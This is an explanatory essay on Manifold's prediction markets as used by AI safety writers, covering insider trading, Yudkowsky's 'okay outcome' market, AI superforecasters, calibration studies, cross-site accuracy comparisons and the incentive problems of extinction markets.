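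The usual defence of insider trading, which Kevin Roose heard at Manifest, is that it makes prices more accurate. *Prediction Markets as “Truth Machines”* (2026) gives a much bigger example. An anonymous trader won over $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, hours before the American raid of January 2026. Anyone who saw the price rise had an early but weak signal that something was about to happen.

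The CAIS market only modestly supports this defence. Outsiders who watched the price climb back from 10% could infer that a statement was likely, and several did. But the price was still only 59% when the statement went online, even though some traders had known the release date for a week. Insiders reveal what they know only if they keep buying until the price reflects it, and these traders had a reason to stop early.

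No early news story spoiled the announcement, and it made headlines. People had gossiped about the statement before the market existed, and Google had mistakenly indexed the page, so a determined searcher could have found it. Manifold gave the rumour a public price and rewarded people for trading on it. Hyperion concluded that insiders trade heavily in many of Manifold's AI markets. This is one trader's impression, but it fits Stephen Grugett's later statement that many active users work at AI companies.

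### Reasons for an okay outcome

Yudkowsky has opened markets himself, including *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, where traders bet on fifteen of his stories about what might go right, plus a few other answers. "Okay" means that humanity achieves at least 20% of the value of the best attainable future and people now living don't die or suffer some other awful fate. Some LessWrong readers found this strangely demanding, because a flourishing civilisation spread over hundreds of galaxies could still fall short.

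In one copy of the market, with 559 traders, the leading answer at 17% was that something simple works, such as training an AI on human writing and rewarding it for being nice. The answer that alignment is easier than Yudkowsky thinks had 15%, and the answer that AI does the alignment research itself had 13%. A slow and gradual path to superintelligence had 8%. In another copy on Manifold, with 593 traders, the slow path had risen to 18%.

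All these prices are conditional on things turning out okay, so they don't measure how likely that is. Yudkowsky also warned readers that people assign more total probability to an outcome when it is split into a long list of possibilities, so they shouldn't be more hopeful just because he could invent fifteen happy endings.

The market doesn't close until 2200, and if AI kills everyone there will be nobody to pay. Caplan avoided a similar problem by paying Yudkowsky in advance, but Manifold doesn't do this. Most traders can profit only by selling their shares to someone else, which gives them a reason to guess what other traders will find persuasive. A sister market in which users write their own answers is an extreme example. In one copy of that market on Manifold, "We create a truth economy" led with 15%, followed by "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" with 14%. Krantz is a Manifold user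 with a market about establishing a truth economy.

Even so, Yudkowsky's market started a discussion. One LessWrong reader sorted its stories by what each implied a person should do now, then added up the prices in each group. The stories that favored taking current language models very seriously totaled 32%, and those that favored keeping one's day job and watching television totaled 20%. The reader didn't endorse the figures and admitted stretching some of the stories to fit. The exercise depended much more on Yudkowsky's list than on the prices, and a poll might have worked as well.

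### Prices in regular columns

Alexander has probably done more than any other writer to show Manifold's prices to people who worry about AI, through his blog's regular column on prediction markets. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), he wrote that he still wasn't sure he understood what Manifold was. A year earlier, he had asked Manifold's users whether AI would be able to make a pretty good full-length film by 2028. When OpenAI announced its video generator Sora in February 2024, the price rose from about 30% to about 40%. Alexander used the rise to show how much Sora had changed expectations, but said he couldn't explain an earlier fall in the price.

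Mowshowitz used prices in much the same way after the Olympiad, as a rough measure of how surprised people should be. Before Manifold, a blogger who wanted such a measure usually had to find a suitable Metaculus question. Alexander could write his own question on Manifold, and a year later it had a price history.

None of these examples shows that Manifold changed what AI safety writers believed, because nobody recorded their opinions before and after they looked at a price. Alexander and the traders in his film market were reacting to the same announcement, and he might have become just as optimistic about AI films without the market. The examples also leave out researchers who checked a price and ignored it, or who quietly changed plans because of it, since they would have left no trace.

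Alexander's Astral Codex Ten column, *Mantic Monday*, doesn't depend on Manifold either. When the US government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in 2026, he assessed the damage to the company using Ventuals, where traders could bet on Anthropic's future valuation, and Polymarket, where the chance of a valuation above $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76% and then recovered to 83%.

### Manifest and the AI forecasters

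Manifold's Manifest conference has brought many of these people together every year since 2023. The 2026 meeting took place at Lighthaven, a campus that is also a centre of the rationalist movement. *Prediction Market Philosophers Got What They Wanted. They’re Not Happy About It* reports that talks about markets competed with sessions on the odds that AI will kill everyone. Attendees could use Manifold to bet on whether someone would break a bone. Kalshi and Polymarket, which had sponsored earlier meetings, were absent.

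The attendees' worries about sports betting are understandable. Asterisk reports that sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together make up over 80% of Polymarket's. David Bensoussan, who has made $1.6 million in trading profits, asked what sports had to do with informing the public. In another 2026 instalment of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Alexander wrote that if prediction markets had served as a Trojan horse for gambling, his own advocacy might share the blame. Manifold bears less responsibility because it uses only play money.

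After Manifest, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that he couldn't remember whether anyone there had talked about the industry's enormous growth, because "all eyes were on the AI superforecasters". These are usually leading language models inside a program that guides them through research and estimation. He asked one, from a company called FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes, at a cost of $8. A rival system from Preseen estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. By November, Alexander was reporting in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

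AI progress, the subject AI safety writers care about most, is the exception. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year.

He had already found it hard to accept a forecast he didn't like. When he asked how likely a US–China treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, was, FutureSearch gave it 1% and Preseen 2.2%. People in his movement were putting their money and energy into getting such a treaty. He had an "uh oh" moment, then decided that these systems were probably not good at such questions. He may well have been right, but he noticed that he had rejected the AI forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.

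Alexander still sees a use for prediction markets when different AIs disagree, because a market can combine their forecasts into one number that everyone can cite. Forecasting labour would also become so cheap that hundreds of AI agents could bet on any question a member of the public asked, including the kind that now attracts no traders on Manifold. He sees an argument that this would favour Manifold over Kalshi and Polymarket, but he expects the two larger companies to find a way to win.

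## How accurate Manifold has been, in general and on AI

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, posted on LessWrong in August 2026, is the only known study of Manifold's accuracy with separate figures for AI. Its author soon decided to take it down. The study covers the site's resolved yes-or-no markets, leaving out cancelled ones. The author used an AI model, Opus 5, to collect each market's price three days after it opened, halfway between its opening and its resolution, and three days before it resolved. The study excludes markets that lasted less than seven days or drew fewer than three traders, which were about a third of the total.

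On average, prices overstated the chance of YES by about 8 percentage points three days after a market opened, 6 at its midpoint and 1 three days before it resolved. In markets that would take a year to resolve, prices three days after opening held essentially no information beyond the base rate, though they became informative later.

Accuracy improved with the total mana traded, and the first 1,000 mana brought most of the improvement. Above 10,000 mana, accuracy stopped improving or got slightly worse, which the author couldn't explain. A commenter suggested that the most entertaining questions attract a lot of bets and are hard to predict.

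### AI compared with other topics

The author also calculated Brier skill scores for Manifold's 100 most common topic tags, measuring each against the tag's own base rate.

| Tag | Markets | Resolved YES | Skill, 3 days after opening | Skill, midpoint | Skill, 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| us-politics | 6,146 | 35.6% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
| openai | 1,314 | 33.6% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
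| ai | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| technical-ai-timelines | 962 | 36.8% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| ai-safety | 464 | 24.4% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| mathematics | 400 | 34.7% | 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.394 |

Someone who answered 24.4% to every "ai-safety" question would get a Brier score of 0.244 × 0.756, or about 0.184. After three days of trading, Manifold's prices on those questions had a skill score of 0.109, so their Brier score was 0.184 × (1 − 0.109), or about 0.164, which is only about a ninth lower. Three days before resolution, their Brier score was about 0.063.

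The same calculation for the "ai" tag gives an early Brier score of about 0.181. This is worse than the "ai-safety" score, although the "ai" traders showed more skill. A larger share of "ai-safety" questions resolve NO, so a forecaster who knows only the base rate gets a good Brier score on them.

AI isn't unusually hard for Manifold's traders to predict. The "ai" tag ranked 42nd of 100 for early skill, "openai" 20th and "ai-safety" 80th. The author was puzzled that "chatgpt" did so much better, with an early score of 0.305. Perhaps ChatGPT questions are more often about products due within weeks, but the study has no figures for how long each topic's markets lasted.

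These scores cover only settled questions. Manifold is less than five years old, so none of those questions took longer than that to settle, and the markets on AGI by 2036 aren't included. Ryan Kidd raised this as a reservation about his own $2,000 grant to a project that tracks the accuracy of forecasting sites. He regularly consulted Manifold and Metaculus when making decisions, but the AI questions he cared about most were long-range, and accuracy on short-range questions might not carry over to them.

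### Filtering with hindsight

A commenter on the August study soon found a flaw in how it selected markets. The selection relied on facts that nobody had when the prices were set, such as how long each market would last and how many traders it would attract.

The seven-day filter makes early prices look more inflated than they were, because it removes markets that quickly resolve YES but keeps those that run to their deadline and resolve NO. For example, if someone opens a market on whether a company will release a new model by December and the release comes four days later, the filter excludes that market. If there is no release, the market runs until December and stays in the sample. Sorting markets by how long they lasted creates a similar problem for the finding about year-long questions. The late scores are hard to apply to a live market because a reader often can't tell that it is three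 days from resolution.

The author accepted the criticism and tried to use each market's scheduled closing date instead, but found that Manifold overwrites that date when a market resolves early. After considering other fixes, the author said they would return the post to draft, hiding it from readers. They do not appear to have published a corrected version. The figures for AI are still the best available, but they are rough.

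### Why new markets lean towards YES

A more careful study, *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, October 2026), compared 6,150 markets in which users asked about their own futures ("Will I finish my thesis draft by Friday?") with 6,272 markets by other users about outside events. Final prices were 4.4 points too high on people's own futures and 0.9 points too high on outside events. The study has no separate results for AI.

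Their data also suggest why early prices lean towards YES. About 90% of the markets on outside events opened at Manifold's default of 50%, but only 42% resolved YES. Human traders pulled these prices down by 4.5 points on average during the first day, and other trades pushed them back up slightly. The typical price was then around 45%, three to four points too high. For ordinary questions, this is probably a better estimate of the early bias than the August study's 8 points.

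Traders were much slower to mark down markets on people's goals, lowering those prices by only 0.8 points on the first day. The August study tentatively attributes a good part of the overall bias to New Year's resolutions for 2024. There were 6,082 such markets, only 16.3% resolved YES, and their early skill score was −0.277, worse than always forecasting the base rate. If that's right, the overall bias isn't a good reason to subtract 8 points from the price of every new AI market.

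A second, milder fault is that prices tend to be too close to 50%. Bayesian Investor noticed this as a trader, and Chen and colleagues found the same thing. On Chen and colleagues' fitted curve, outside events priced at 80% happened about 85% of the time.

### Manifold against other forecasters

Comparing Manifold's accuracy with another site's requires forecasts on the same questions at the same time. A Metaculus employee made such a comparison in early 2023, using 64 questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Averaged over the life of each question, the Brier score was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, and Metaculus had the better score on 48 of the 64.

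The employee disclosed the conflict of interest and published the code. A bigger problem is that the questions weren't a random sample. The bot's operator had picked them by personal preference, and many were about effective altruist topics or the war in Ukraine. Forecasts about one war tend to be right or wrong together. Metaculus also had many more forecasters on these questions, while some of the Manifold markets probably had fewer than ten trades. The result is good evidence that Metaculus was more accurate in Manifold's first year or so, at least on the kind of question Metaculus tends to ask.

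Manifold also did poorly in a forecasting contest run by Astral Codex Ten. According to a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, its prices were less accurate than a simple average of guesses from the same number of contestants. A frequent trader who posts as "Manifold user" agreed ("we did perform badly") but said that most of today's top traders either had not joined by then or had too little mana to move prices.

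Manifold did better on the 2022 US midterm elections. First Sigma's *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?* scored each site's forecasts from the day before the vote. Metaculus came first, followed by FiveThirtyEight, which built a statistical model from polls. Manifold was about average, ahead of the real-money sites Polymarket and PredictIt. Manifold still presents this on its Calibration page as a success over real-money markets.

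First Sigma was much more cautious, partly because the blogger's own bets had affected Manifold's accuracy. The blogger was one of Manifold's largest traders, trusted FiveThirtyEight's forecast, and held by far the biggest position on the Democrats keeping the Senate. That position moved Manifold's price towards FiveThirtyEight's forecast, which turned out to be more accurate. A separate Manifold site for a tournament, with the same trading rules but different users, gave the Republicans a 74% chance of taking the Senate, compared with 58% on the main site. The Democrats kept it, and the tournament site finished last in the comparison. First Sigma treated the whole election as roughly one data point because the races were so closely linked, and estimated that it would take 10 to 50 similar results to establish a real difference between the sites.

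Real-money markets forecast the 2024 presidential election better than Manifold did. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* says that Manifold, Metaculus and the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 50% chance, while Polymarket and other real-money markets gave him about 60%. Trump won, so a 60% forecast earned a Brier score of 0.16 and a 50% forecast earned 0.25 (lower is better). But this is weak evidence that 60% was the better estimate, because a Trump win was only 1.2 times as likely if the correct probability was 60% as if it was 50%. Scott Alexander had trusted the forecasters without money at stake partly because of First Sigma's results from 2022, and he didn't think one election proved him wrong.

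An undergraduate planned to test Manifold directly against Polymarket by comparing at least 150 pairs of markets with identical terms, using prices from a week before resolution, but no final result seems to have been published. The student also opened a Manifold market on whether Polymarket would prove significantly more accurate. Traders put the chance at 55% in one copy of that market and 44% in another. An early plot of about 100 pairs showed some Manifold prices that had barely moved for weeks while Polymarket's changed. In one case, on how many Starship launches would reach space in 2024, hardly anyone on Manifold was paying attention and the price stayed wrong. The student had also accidentally paired markets on the November interest-rate decisions of two consecutive years.

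The largest matched comparison is wasabipesto's *Calibration City*, which later became the website Brier.fyi. By mid-2025 it had linked 931 markets across Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. Kalshi led by a few percent, but no site was best on every topic. Kalshi and Polymarket were good at sports, and Metaculus was best at science. Manifold's co-founder Austin Chen, who had given the project $5,100, wrote that he was "slightly peeved at how low Manifold currently ranks". He hoped the ranking would push Manifold's team to find out why.

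On this evidence, Manifold is somewhat less accurate than Metaculus and probably less accurate than the big real-money sites too, though these gaps are small compared with the difference in accuracy between early and late prices. Most of the evidence comes from questions about elections, wars and sport, and nobody seems to have published a matched comparison on AI questions alone. Asterisk reported in 2026 that the questions on Manifold and Metaculus still overlapped too little with those on Kalshi and Polymarket for a useful comparison.

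### A critic and a defender

The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, writing in 2024 after more than a year of daily use, went further, arguing that Manifold's predictions weren't particularly good, partly because of its design. The critic cited each site's own overall Brier score, 0.111 for Metaculus and 0.168 for Manifold. These scores can't show which site predicts better because the sites have different questions. If only 5% of a site's questions resolved YES, someone who answered 5% every time would score 0.0475, better than either site's score.

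On the 64 matched questions, which came from Metaculus, Manifold scored 0.107, far better than its site-wide figure, and the gap between the sites was less than half as large. Timing matters just as much as the choice of questions. For markets on outside events opened since 2025, Chen and colleagues calculated a Brier score of 0.183 a day after opening and 0.062 at the final price. Manifold's site-wide figure comes from a random sample of trades at all stages of a market, so it includes many early mistakes that other traders soon corrected. The critic later agreed that the sites' own scores deserve little weight.

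The critic's complaint about the flow of mana is harder to dismiss. Prices are supposed to become more accurate because good forecasters gain mana and bad ones run out. But users could also gain mana by asking popular questions, by betting on tasks they had set themselves, or by reacting to news a few minutes before everyone else. Some made large amounts of mana on "whalebait", markets that depended only on how much other rich users would spend. Others borrowed mana, gambled it and abandoned their accounts if they lost.

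A Manifold user replied that most of this was out of date. The site had stopped making loans, hidden whalebait markets, and made question writers pay for their own liquidity, so question writers no longer earned new mana just by attracting traders. The critic answered that people still had the mana they had made under the old rules. The user thought the bad traders among them had mostly lost it since, and cited the biggest winner from the most famous whalebait market, who had lost everything on bad predictions. Both argued from the few accounts they knew, and neither had figures for the whole site.

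The Manifold user also said that the bias towards YES had disappeared from markets since mid-2023, judging by prices at the midpoint. This fits what Chen and colleagues later found for the final prices of ordinary questions. Rasooly and Rozzi, who had no stake in the argument, judged Manifold's markets to be remarkably well calibrated and about as accurate as those on more traditional sites. But the two people in the argument agreed about one kind of market, which is the kind AI safety writers might most want to use.

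### Why extinction markets fail

Suppose a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity within ten years is priced at 20%. A NO share costs 0.80 mana and pays 1 if humanity survives. A YES share costs 0.20 and pays 1 only if nobody is left to spend it. A trader who wants mana will therefore sell YES or buy NO, whether the true risk is 1% or 90%. If every trader did this, the price would fall towards zero regardless of the danger. A Manifold user accepted that such incentives can't work on any platform "because you'd be dead".

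The price may not fall all the way, because a NO share ties up mana for ten years. If traders can earn 5% a year on other markets, 1 mana would grow to 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, in that time. At a price *p*, a NO share costs 1 − *p* and pays 1, so it beats those other markets only if 1 / (1 − *p*) is more than 1.63. That requires a price above about 39%. Below that level, even a trader who is certain that humanity will survive does better elsewhere, so the price might stay at 30% for years.

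Waiting distorts other long-range AI markets as well. If an event has a true chance of 10% over ten years, someone who plans to hold NO shares to the end needs a price above about 45% to match the 5% return, and someone holding YES needs a price below about 6%. Between those prices, neither has a reason to bet. Manifold's loans used to reduce this problem by letting traders reuse part of their mana, but one Manifold user thought the loans had mostly hidden it by encouraging people to bet more than they could afford. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) examines another possible remedy, paying interest on open positions. Interest could make long waits worthwhile, but it wouldn't help someone holding YES shares on extinction.

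An extinction market's price stays near zero unless someone buys YES. A few buyers may hope to resell when other people become more frightened, in which case the price follows the mood among traders. According to the critic, a small number of users with very large mana balances held some extinction markets at the level they wanted, even though they were bound to lose mana by it. They seem to have done it to draw attention to the risk, and some had made most of their mana on whalebait. A price of 10% on such a market may therefore be the sincere opinion of two or three people with enough mana to hold it there. On Metaculus, anyone can give the same forecast without staking anything, though a forecaster who is right about extinction won't survive to get credit for it.
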